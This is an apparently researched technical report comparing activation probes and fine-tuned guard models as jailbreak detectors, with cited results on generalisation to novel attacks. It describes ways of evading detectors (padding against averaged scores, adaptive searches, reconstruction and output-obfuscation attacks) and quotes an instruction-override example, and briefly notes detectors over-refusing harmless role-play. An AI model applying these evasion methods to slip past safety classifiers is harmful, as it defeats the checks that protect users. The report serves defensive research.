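# Activation probes versus fine-tuned guard models for detecting novel jailbreaks

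## What are activation probes, guard models and novel jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce content it would normally refuse. Companies that run language models use detectors to catch such prompts, and this report compares two kinds. An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is the numbers the model computes while it processes a request. A guard model is a second language model, fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to label text as harmful or safe. Google DeepMind has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini (Kramár, Engels et al., *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Anthropic has run a probe and a guard model together on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Cunningham, Wei et al., *Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). A novel jailbreak is one unlike anything in a detector's training data, which makes it hard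 for either kind to catch.

### Jailbreaks and attack families

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the hazard from the attack. The hazard is the potential harm, such as a violent crime or a breach of privacy. The attack is the technique that gets the request past the safeguards, such as role-play or an encoding that hides the words. Any technique can be combined with any hazard. Across eight openly downloadable models, Maple and colleagues found unsafe answers to 11.08% of plainly worded harmful prompts and to 18.65% of the same prompts rewritten with known jailbreak techniques.

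An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that share a technique. Researchers have not agreed on one list of families. Maple and colleagues use four, which they divide into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) lists seven. It analyses a red-teaming challenge, in which people attack a system to test it, and just over half of the adversarial dialogues used impersonation or a fictional scenario. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into four types and fifteen patterns. Whether an attack counts as belonging to a new family therefore depends on how finely researchers divide the families.

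### One request, two detectors

A user might type, "You are a pirate captain who obeys no rules. Tell me how to get red wine out of a tablecloth." The request is harmless, but its first sentence looks like the opening of many role-play jailbreaks.

The protected model (the one whose users' requests and answers the detector checks) first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, a list of numbers that carries what the model has worked out about that token in its context. These vectors are the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used for most experiments, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Fomin takes a single vector, from the last layer at the last token of the user's message, and feeds it to a linear probe:

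p = σ(w · h + b)

The vector h holds the activations, w is a list of 4,096 weights and b is a single number; training sets both w and b. The function σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. If p were 0.2 for the tablecloth question and the operator had set a threshold of 0.5, the request would go through because p is below the threshold. The protected model has to compute h anyway to answer, so the only extra work is one multiplication and one addition per weight.

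A guard model processes the text from scratch. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which software wraps the user's message in a template that explains the classification task, and a fine-tuned language model predicts the next token as its verdict. Another model generates the training prompts and answers from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A second classifier checks the answer token by token and can stop it midway. Other guard models, called exchange classifiers, judge the answer together with its prompt. A developer can also skip the fine-tuning and ask a general language model whether a text is harmful. This is called a prompted classifier, and several of the comparisons below include one.

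Either detector could wrongly flag our pirate prompt. If nearly all the role-play in the training data was harmful, both the probe and the guard model may have learned to treat role-play itself as a warning sign, and the user would get a refusal instead of advice about salt and cold water. Maple and colleagues found that three of the larger protected models in their benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain prompts. They suspect that these models may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

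Anyone can run a guard model on text, but only someone who runs the protected model or holds its weights can use a probe, because a probe needs that model's activations.

### How researchers score a detector

The detection rate is the share of harmful items that a detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. With the threshold at 0.5, Fomin's probe flagged 71.2% of jailbreaks and 6.8% of harmless prompts. At 0.9, it flagged 59.5% and 3.7%. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate, and two detectors are comparable only when both rates come from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues set every classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, before comparing how many attacks each one misses.

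AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it can be calculated without choosing one. But an operator has to choose a threshold, and will choose one where false alarms are very rare. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss attacks at that threshold. Hawkins and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 and a miss rate of 8% for jailbreaks that argue from ethics.

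Attack success rate measures the protected model and the detector together. An attack succeeds if it obtains harmful content and nothing blocks it, so a low rate may be due as much to the model's own refusals as to the detector. The rate also depends on how successes are counted. Cunningham and colleagues have language models grade each answer against a list of the details a harmful answer would contain, and they count an attack as blocked if the classifier flags it at any point while the model is writing. They acknowledge that this may underestimate the attack success rate.

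Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, which affects much of how detectors are designed. If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate flags 95 of them, along with about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Only about 9% of its flags are correct. Detecting all 100 harmful exchanges would leave that share at about 9%, while halving the false alarm rate instead would raise it to about 16%.

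The figure of 100 is illustrative, but the order of magnitude of the flags is realistic. The system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on Claude traffic in December 2025 flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. If 100 of the million were harmful and the system caught every one, four flags in five would still be mistakes. Kramár and colleagues account for the same concern when they choose a threshold. In totaling a probe's errors, they weight the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate on attacks, and 25 times as heavily as the false alarm rate on harmless cybersecurity questions. They can tolerate more mistakes on those questions, which look like attacks.

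### Four meanings of "novel"

Papers that claim success on "novel", "unseen" or "held-out" (kept out of training) jailbreaks use these terms in at least four different senses.

The mildest kind of novelty is a new prompt from a dataset that the detector trained on. Fomin assembled about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, harmless text and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in an e-mail or document for the model to read). The probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.997 on new prompts from its training datasets.

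To test the probe on unseen datasets, Fomin retrained it once for each dataset, leaving that dataset out of training and then testing on it. The AUROC across all these tests combined fell to 0.912. One likely reason is that most of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can score well by recognizing a dataset's style. The activations do carry that style, since a separate classifier could use them to identify which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. But removing the features most suspected of being shortcuts barely changed the result, and Fomin does not claim to have proved the cause.

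Guard models can also lose accuracy on new prompts, though the best-known measurement of the drop is hard to interpret. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that its training data included the public prompts. But the two sets also differ in other ways. Many of the new prompts present a request as research or business, and far fewer of them are harmless (10 of 145, against 600 of the 1,300 that Young counts as public), so a guard that lets too much through scores far lower on the new set. The accuracy of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, from IBM, fell by only 6.5 points on the same prompts. The test shows that a score on public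 prompts can be badly misleading, but not how much of the gap comes from novelty.

A third meaning of "novel jailbreak" is an attack from a new family. Hawkins and colleagues use this definition. They trained a text classifier on all attack types but one, then tested it on the type they had left out. The classifier was a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small, older language model, so it amounts to a very small guard model. It caught between 92% and 100% of the unseen type. This is limited evidence that a detector can generalise to new techniques, because the test was fairly easy. Three of the five types tested belong to one larger group, so close relatives of the unseen attack stayed in the training data. Most of the type labels came from another classifier with an accuracy of somewhat over 80%, so some examples of the "unseen" type were probably mislabelled and stayed in as well. All the prompts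 also came from the same few sources.

Using many datasets, Fomin left out a whole category at a time (all the jailbreaks or all the plain harmful requests). AUROC fell a further 2.8 points compared with leaving out single datasets. Accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6% on plain harmful requests, but by only one point on jailbreaks.

Finally, an attack can be new because it is adaptive, meaning that someone built it to get past the detector under test using feedback from that detector. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran automated searches for prompts that would get past each of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. A linear probe on one middle layer separated plain harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the prompts from the search, because the search had pushed their scores into the range of harmless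 text. The guard model cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, but this result depended on the search method. A different method, using a thirtieth of the compute, got 19% of its attacks past the same guard. AI developers had already published stronger designs than the simple probe tested here, but Kramár and colleagues say that their own probes do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

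A result under one of these four meanings does not carry over to another, and the meanings are not ordered by difficulty. In the experiments above, a new dataset hurt the performance of Fomin's probe more than a new attack type hurt that of the classifier from Hawkins and colleagues. Many test sets also mix the meanings. For example, Kramár and colleagues test on harmful prompts that were absent from training and rewritten with published jailbreak techniques that were also absent, so a miss could come from either change. Later sections therefore state which meaning applies to each result, and a section near the end describes what a fair test would have to control.

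### The dispute

Does access to the protected model's own computation help on unseen attacks, or does it tie the detector to that model's errors?

Probes may have an advantage on disguised requests because they read the protected model's activations. If an attacker hides a request in a riddle or a cipher, the protected model must work out the request before it can give a useful answer, and a probe may detect the result in its activations. A guard model has to solve the riddle by itself, and it is usually smaller than the protected model. Cunningham and colleagues offer some support for this argument. When they scored the same attempted jailbreaks with different detectors, a probe agreed less with a guard model than two guard models agreed with each other, although all had trained on similar data. The probe therefore seems to use information that the guard models do not.

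However, a jailbreak works by making the protected model treat a harmful request as acceptable. If the model's activations reflect that mistake, so does the probe's input. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue more broadly that safeguards built around a model are more likely to fail on inputs that move the model off its safe behaviour. They treat this as an open empirical question, and their measurements do not settle it. They could not distinguish the overlap in failures between any two safeguards from the overlap between two runs of the same attack with no safeguard present.

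Both arguments can be right, because they compare the probe with different models. A probe may make different mistakes from a guard model and still fail on the same prompts as the protected model. Those shared failures are the dangerous ones, because a prompt that the protected model refuses does no harm even if the probe misses it. The relevant test is therefore how the probe scores unseen attacks that the protected model would answer.

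## How does each kind of detector reach its verdict?

A guard model does far more computing than a probe, but the last step is almost the same arithmetic in both.

### From activations to a score

Suppose the protected model computed three numbers per token instead of 4,096. At one token, the layer that the probe reads gives h = (0.5, −1, 2), and training has set the weights to w = (1, 0.5, −1) and b to 0. The token's score is

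w · h + b = (1 × 0.5) + (0.5 × −1) + (−1 × 2) + 0 = −2

This score, called a logit, can be any number. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a probability. A logit of −2 becomes 0.12, a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 4 becomes 0.98.

Training finds w and b from labelled examples and leaves the protected model unchanged. For each example it computes a loss, usually −ln of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A score of −2 gives a loss of 0.13 if the text is harmless and 2.13 if it is harmful. Training then adjusts w and b in small steps to reduce the total loss. These steps move w towards the activations of harmful examples that scored too low and away from those of harmless examples that scored too high.

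A developer can also calculate the weights directly. In the difference-of-means method, w is the average activation vector of the harmful examples minus the average of the harmless ones. If those averages are (2, 1, −1) and (0, 1, 1), then w = (2, 0, −2). The second number gets no weight because its average is the same in both groups. Setting b to −2 gives a score of zero halfway between the two averages, and any text closer to the harmful average gets a positive score. The method is quick, but it doesn't account for how much each number varies within a group. If the third number varied widely among harmless prompts, it would still keep its full weight, whereas step-by-step training could put more weight on the first number instead.

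The probe scores each token in a prompt, so it needs a rule for combining the scores. If a four-token prompt has scores of −2, −2, −2 and +4, the mean is −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.38, and a probe with a threshold of 0.5 lets the prompt through. The maximum is 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98, so a probe with the same weights and threshold blocks the prompt if it uses the maximum instead.

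An attacker can beat the mean with padding. For example, if 20 tokens out of 1,000 score +4 and the rest score −2, the mean is −1.88. Padding doesn't lower the maximum, but one stray high score is enough to cause a false alarm, and a longer text has more chances to produce one. Fomin's probe instead reads only the last token of the user's message. That works only if the protected model has carried all the relevant information forward to that token.

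*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) considers six ways of combining the scores from a probe on Llama-3.3-70B that detects high-stakes conversations rather than jailbreaks. One method averages the scores over a short moving window and takes the highest average, which is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. With a window of two tokens, the four scores above give a combined score of 1, or a probability of 0.73.

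### Scoring an unfinished answer

Chatbots usually show an answer as the model generates it, so a detector that waits for the end may be too late to block it. A probe can score each token as soon as the model processes it, because the token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Training the probe to do this is difficult because the labels describe whole conversations, while the probe has to judge partial ones.

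Two conversations might both open with a request for help with a heist film. One then asks for dialogue, and the other asks for a working method of defeating a particular alarm. The opening is harmless in both, but in the second conversation it is labelled "harmful". If the training data has equal numbers of each kind, the ordinary loss on the shared opening is lowest when the probe gives it a 0.5 probability of being harmful. A probe trained this way would give too high a score to harmless requests about heist films, and the operator would have to raise the threshold to avoid flagging them.

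Cunningham and colleagues changed how they trained the probe that Anthropic later ran on Claude traffic in two ways. First, they average the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so an isolated spike has little effect. One token at +4 among fifteen at −2 gives an average of −1.63, and it takes six tokens at +4 to bring the average above zero.

They also weight the loss at each position by e^z, where z is the averaged score there, and normalize the weights to sum to 1. (The formula also has a temperature, which they set to 1.) For example, if the averaged scores at four positions are −2, −2, −2 and +4, the last position gets 99.3% of the weight and the others about 0.2% each. If the conversation is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.03, compared with 1.60 if all positions counted equally. The probe can therefore give the opening low scores with almost no increase in loss, provided that it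 gives high scores once the harm appears. If the conversation is harmless, the same four scores give a loss of 3.99 instead of 1.10. This heavier penalty for false alarms suits a detector that runs during generation, where one mistaken flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

In use, the probe replaces the window with a running average that gives older scores less and less weight, so that the system has to store only one number between tokens.

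Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 attempts by human red-teamers to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Either change alone reduced the attack success rate, and the two together reduced it most. A window of about 16 tokens did better than no averaging or much longer windows. The probe also reads every layer of the protected model, by joining the layers' vectors into one long list. Versions that read fewer layers let more attacks through. The probe's main results come from the same set of attacks, so they may slightly overstate its performance if the researchers also used those attacks to choose the settings.

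Cunningham and colleagues trained this probe to match the probability of harm that a guard model, a constitutional classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, assigned to each training conversation. Labels taken straight from the synthetic data worked about as well. Using more than about a quarter of the available conversations did not improve the probe.

### How a guard model produces a label

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B to classify conversations by following written instructions. Each input contains an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, a list of harm categories with a description of what is and is not acceptable in each, the conversation, and the required reply format. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds the codes of the violated categories.

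In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant replies, "Go to the zoo, steal one." Only the answer is unsafe, under the category for criminal planning. The same model judges both the question and the answer, and only the wording of its instructions changes.

"Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so an operator can read the probability that Llama Guard gives to that first token and set a threshold on it, as with a probe. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes an open 3-billion-parameter guard that receives a yes-or-no question about the text, and the question can be a custom rule. The guard compares only the logits for "yes" and "no". If these are 3 and 1, the score is σ(3 − 1) = 0.88. In a standard language model, each logit is a weighted sum of the final layer's activations, h. The difference between two logits is also a weighted sum of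 h, so the guard's score has the form σ(w · h), like a probe's. But h comes from the guard's own final layer, and fine-tuning has changed the layers beneath it for this task.

Meta's red team hand-labelled a small dataset for Llama Guard, consisting of 13,997 prompts with an answer to each. About half of the prompts were safe, and only 89 concerned suicide or self-harm. Inan and colleagues used three quarters of the data for fine-tuning and the rest for testing. They removed categories from some of the inputs so that the model would rely on the list of categories it was given instead of a fixed idea of harm. If they removed every category that a text violated, they changed its label to "safe".

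*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a much larger effort, which trained guards of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters on more than 1.19 million examples. Other Qwen models labelled much of the data by vote. The team also wrote pairs of prompts with similar wording and opposite labels, such as one about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the guards would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm.

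Qwen3Guard can also label a text "controversial". To create that label, the team trained models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples and marked the texts that the models classified differently. An operator can then count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). This choice greatly affects benchmark scores. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the 8-billion-parameter guard had an F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another benchmark, Aegis, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The guard's average of 90.0 across English prompt benchmarks uses the better mode for each, but an operator would not know in advance which to choose.

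Guards also differ in what they count as a violation. Meta's Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model that also accepts images, uses 14 hazard categories, such as violent crimes, privacy and hate, but has none for jailbreak techniques (*Llama Guard 4 12B*). Alibaba's Qwen3Guard does have a jailbreak category, for prompts that explicitly try to override the protected model's instructions or training. The prompt about the pirate who obeys no rules and wants to clean a tablecloth should therefore be safe under Meta's categories but might count as a jailbreak under Alibaba's. If the guards disagreed, a benchmark would mark one of them wrong even though both worked as designed.

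Meta offers a separate detector for jailbreak techniques themselves. In an example from *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a message that begins by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions gets a jailbreak score of 1.000, while a benign message gets 0.001. The detector reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning each one. If an attack is spread across a long prompt, there might be no segment that contains all of it.

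### From a written constitution to a trained guard

Llama Guard's training began with human-written prompts. A constitution lets a developer cover a new kind of harm without first collecting real attempts at it.

The constitution that Sharma and colleagues published for chemical weapons lists harmful topics, such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. It also has a much longer list of harmless topics, which keeps the classifiers from refusing too much. These include high-school chemistry and common medicines. Some reuse the vocabulary of the harmful topics in an innocent setting, such as the purification of natural gas or "increasing concentration when working".

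A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to each request. Such models still sometimes refuse, so a prompted classifier removes the refusals from the data.

Next, software and language models disguise the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the surrounding instructions and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination, while keeping the meaning. They do this to harmless examples as well as harmful ones, so the guard is less likely to classify a prompt as harmful just because it is disguised. Another model uses descriptions of known techniques to write new attacks, including long ones and ones that unfold over several messages. Finally, Sharma and colleagues add ordinary harmless text collected from contractors and fine-tune the guard on everything.

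They prefer fine-tuning to a prompted classifier because a developer can add examples of attacks the model missed in testing and retrain it, and because a specialised model can be smaller and so need less compute to run.

The pipeline covers new requests better than it covers new techniques. The model that writes the requests can produce thousands of variations on a category, but the disguises start from techniques that someone has already described. Catching a new attack family still depends on how well the guard generalises. Sharma and colleagues found that more kinds of disguise, more data and larger guards generally helped.

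Sharma and colleagues point out that these labelled examples could also train a linear probe, and Cunningham and colleagues later trained one on them. This is one of the few cases in which a probe and a guard model were trained on data from the same source.

### Input, output and exchange classifiers

Sharma and colleagues paired an input classifier, which checks the prompt before the protected model answers, with an output classifier, which receives only the answer. The input classifier generates its verdict as text, as Llama Guard does. The output classifier has an added linear layer that scores every token. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a streaming version of Qwen3Guard with a similar per-token layer.

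The output classifier also has to learn to score fragments from labels for whole texts, but Sharma and colleagues handled this differently. Early in training, each token's prediction is used on its own. Later, the prediction for a fragment is the highest score so far, because the system cannot undo a decision to stop. When Cunningham and colleagues tried this method on their probe, the probe missed more attacks than it did with the weighted loss.

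Red-teamers found a weakness in checking the prompt and the answer separately. In what Cunningham and colleagues call a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful question across several functions in a computer program and asks the model to put it back together. No single part of the prompt looks harmful, so the input classifier may pass it. In an output obfuscation attack, the user tells the model to replace sensitive names with innocent ones, for example by calling chemicals food flavourings. The answer then looks like a recipe to a classifier that has not seen the prompt. Sharma and colleagues had already trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes, but the weakness remained.

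These disguises also make the protected model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The drop depends on the disguise, and attackers can look for one that lowers accuracy less.

An exchange classifier closes much of the gap because it judges the answer together with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues built one that checks the prompt first, then the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. It can detect when the model starts to reassemble a scattered question, or when "flavourings" in the answer matches a substitution in the prompt. It needed no special training, because their existing input classifier worked well when they gave it the answer too. Llama Guard 4 also judges the answer together with the prompt. According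 to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, an operator must include the user's message as context when checking an answer, and leave out the answer when checking a prompt.

In red-teaming, the pair of separate classifiers had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. That is about half the rate, but the difference could be chance. If both systems were equally easy to break and the failures were independent, the exchange classifier would have 2 or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the separate output classifier was smaller than the exchange classifier. A stronger argument for exchange classifiers is that some attacks are unreadable without the prompt.

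A probe can also work at either stage. Fomin's probe is an input classifier. A probe that runs while the model is answering is an exchange classifier without any extra design, because the activations at each answer token depend on the whole conversation so far.

### What each detector can see

The activations reflect everything the protected model has read, including any instructions the operator placed before the conversation, but a probe can use only what a weighted sum can extract from them. More training examples will not help a probe draw a distinction that the model has not computed, or has stored in a form that a weighted sum cannot separate. This may partly explain why Anthropic's probe stopped improving after a quarter of the data.

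A guard model classifies only the text the operator passes to it, and its accuracy is limited by its own ability. Fine-tuning can change all of its layers, so it can learn distinctions that the protected model doesn't make. It can also be as large as the protected model if the operator accepts the higher cost. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the first constitutional classifiers they put through red-teaming from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model the classifiers protected. Their next version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

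Some guard models are built from a model they protect. Meta made Llama Guard 4 by pruning Llama 4 Scout, one of the models it is meant to protect, and fine-tuning the result. The guard still computes its own activations from the text, but its fine-tuning started from some of Scout's weights, so both models may fail to recognize some of the same attacks.

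## Can a detector reuse the protected model's layers and still be trained like a guard?

Yes, because for a given text, a language model computes its layers in order, and no layer affects the ones below it. A developer can take the activations at some layer and, instead of using the protected model's later layers, train separate layers that output "harmful" or "safe". This shared-layer classifier reuses most of the protected model's computation, as a probe does, but it can learn more than a single weighted sum. It can reuse more of that computation when the trained layers start later in the model.

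### A trained head on the last layer

The smallest addition is a head, a short network that takes the last layer's activations as input. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) trained one alongside the part of the model that predicts the next token, without changing the model's weights. A one-layer head is close to a linear probe. A five-layer head scored about 5 F1 points higher than a one-layer head on both prompts and answers, so the last layer holds information that a single weighted sum misses.

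ShieldHead scores every token, but its training labels describe whole texts. Xuan and colleagues begin by giving each token the label of its text, so even "the" is labelled unsafe in an unsafe answer. During training, they keep an average activation vector for safe tokens and another for unsafe ones, using the tokens that the head classifies most confidently. They gradually move each token's label towards the class with the closer average. In their tests, average F1 on prompts was 76.7 without token labels, fell to 75.8 with uncorrected labels and rose to 78.1 with corrected ones.

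Xuan and colleagues also compared the head, on unusually equal terms, with WildGuard, a separate guard model that has its own public training set. They trained the head on that set, using Google's Gemma 2 9B as the base model, and compared it with a version of WildGuard fine-tuned from the same base. The head scored higher on four of five datasets outside the training data. Its average F1 was 79.3 on prompts and 84.3 on answers, against 77.1 and 82.9 for the guard. These gaps are small, and the choice of base model mattered more. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base, the head's average on answers fell to 79.7. None of the five datasets isolates a jailbreak technique, so the comparison doesn't show how well either detector handles new attack families.

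In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) report a far higher headline score for a similar design. They trained a six-layer head on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B, and it reached an F1 of 99.1 on WildJailbreak, a dataset of plain and jailbreak prompts. But they used only the plain prompts, so the score doesn't measure jailbreak detection. On BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0, two general safety datasets, the head scored 82.7 and 83.5, close to the 84.4 and 81.9 they list for WildGuard. They copied WildGuard's scores from other papers and trained their own head on each dataset before testing it there. They also conclude that the model stores safety information in a linearly separable form, meaning that a weighted sum could extract it, but a six-layer network could score this well even if that were false.

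### Adapters that switch on for checking

Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Guard*, put the trained parts inside the model. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)AB

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then A is 4,096 × r and B is r × 4,096. The constant α scales the correction. With r = 32, as in LoRA-Guard, training adjusts 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

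LoRA-Guard adds corrections only to the attention matrices that help determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, along with a linear head that outputs the verdict and the harm categories. To check a text, the operator switches the corrections on and reads the head's output. Switching them off and restoring the original output layer leaves the chat model exactly as it was.

On BeaverTails, LoRA-Guard on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 88% of harmful exchanges and 15% of harmless ones, while Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 52% and 3%. These rates don't show which detector is better, because each pair reflects a different trade-off between catching harm and raising false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every threshold, favours LoRA-Guard by 0.95 to 0.89. But Elesedy and colleagues had trained only LoRA-Guard on other examples from BeaverTails. It performed about as well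 as a Llama Guard 2 fully fine-tuned on that dataset. LoRA-Guard's adapters needed about 10 million extra weights, compared with 8 billion for the separate guard. The adapters also improved on a trained head alone, which suggests that the unmodified last layer lacks some useful distinctions.

LoRA-Guard shares the protected model's weights but little of its computation. A language model stores vectors called keys and values for each token at each layer, in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again for every new token. *RedVisor* (2026), which describes a defence against prompt injection, explains that adapters throughout a model change these vectors, so after switching them on or off, the model can't reuse the cache and has to process the text again. LoRA-Guard therefore saves memory, which matters on a phone, but a check still needs its own pass through the model.

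RedVisor avoids this by placing its adapter only at the top layer. The layers beneath it compute the same thing with or without the adapter, so the check and the answer can share their cache. In *Run One, Get Two* (2026), the checker instead branches off at the first adapted layer and keeps reading the cache that the protected model is building, so the two can run at the same time.

### A streaming guard with its own layers

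Qwen3Guard-Stream, the per-token version of Alibaba's guard, also has heads on a language model's last layer, one to classify the user's prompt and one to classify each token of the answer. But that language model is a separate Qwen3 model, which runs beside the protected model and receives its text. Qwen3Guard-Stream is therefore a guard model with a different kind of output, and it reuses none of the protected model's computation.

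Its training uses another way to get token labels. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes cutting an unsafe answer off after each token and having several language models finish it. If the ordinary Qwen3Guard classifies at least 85% of the endings as unsafe or controversial, the last token before the cut becomes a candidate for the start of the harm. In Llama Guard's tiger example, most endings might be harmless after "Go to the zoo" and harmful after "steal". Language models sometimes turn a harmless opening into something harmful, so a larger model then classifies the fragment based only on the text before the cut. The first token that both tests flag is labeled as the start of the harm, and every later token gets the same label.

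In use, the guard flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row. Judging unfinished text makes it somewhat less accurate. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 81.1 on English answers, against 83.9 for the version that reads the complete answer.

### Retraining one layer of a Claude model

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 paper by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, compares probes, retrained layers and separate guards, all trained on the same data. The researchers started from a large model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family and retrained its last layer as a branch, so that the classifier shared every earlier layer with the original. After each prompt, they asked whether the conversation contained harmful biological information, and they trained the branch to finish the reply with "harmful" or "not". The branch therefore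 learns like a guard that writes its verdict.

The comparison included the whole large model and four smaller models from the same family, all fine-tuned, as well as three linear probes trained on the large model's activations. The smaller models took roughly 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much compute to run as the large one.

The training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons and half harmless. It was an early version of the data used to train the constitutional classifiers, and its prompts were disguised in similar ways. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised questions about dangerous biology, some using disguises absent from training, and another 2,500 prompts from human red-teamers who had attacked Claude 3.5 models. An output classifier had judged that each of the red-teamers' prompts obtained a harmful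 answer. The harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that look harmful but aren't, so false alarm rates were probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues scored the detectors by the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate, using only false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, plotted on a logarithmic scale. This gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%. In an ordinary AUROC, the 0.1% to 1% range would have less than a hundredth of the total weight.

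The branch with one retrained layer performed about as well as the separate classifier a quarter of the model's size, and nearly as well as the fully fine-tuned large model. The two better probes performed between the classifiers that were 2% and 9% of the model's size. One reads the activations at the end of the added question. The other scores every token, keeps a running average in which each new token counts for half, and takes the highest value. The third probe, which averages the activations over the whole prompt, did worse than the smallest classifier. It was trained the same way as the running-average probe, so the gap between them comes from how they combine the tokens.

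A linear probe on a very large model performed about as well as a small guard model, while a single trained layer on the same large model performed about as well as a much larger guard. The study's illustrative estimates put the computation for that layer at a few percent of the model's own. The smaller classifiers might have done better with longer training, though. Cunningham and colleagues say that more data, or distillation from a larger model, could shift the comparison back in favour of the smaller classifiers.

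The study covers prompts only, so it can't show whether a retrained layer would detect harm that appears in the answer. The attacks were also new to the detectors, but they weren't designed to evade them, because the red-teamers didn't know the detectors existed.

The choice of models also makes it harder to tell whether a detector inherits the protected model's errors. The red-team prompts had succeeded against Claude 3.5 models, but the probes and the retrained layer read the activations of a Claude 3 model, which those prompts may not have misled.

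### Why the validation loss was misleading

The single-layer branch was one of the best designs in the comparison, but a developer who chose a detector by its validation loss would have rejected it. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss on the last 100 batches of training data, which the classifiers had not seen before because training made only one pass. On these familiar kinds of prompt, the branch's loss was as high as that of much smaller models, but it did far better than they did on the test set.

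They suggest that the branch generalises better because it builds on a larger model. As with a probe, the frozen layers may already have decoded a disguised request, even when the disguise is new, so the retrained layer may receive activations similar to those in its training data. A small classifier can reach a low loss by learning the disguises in its training data without being able to decode an unfamiliar one.

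The results give little support to the idea that freezing most of the layers also helps directly. It might help because training only one layer leaves less room to learn quirks of the synthetic data, such as a phrase that its generator overuses. If so, performance should have fallen as more layers became trainable. But when the researchers retrained the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, performance showed no clear trend, and the fully fine-tuned model remained slightly ahead of all of them. The size of the underlying model seems to matter more.

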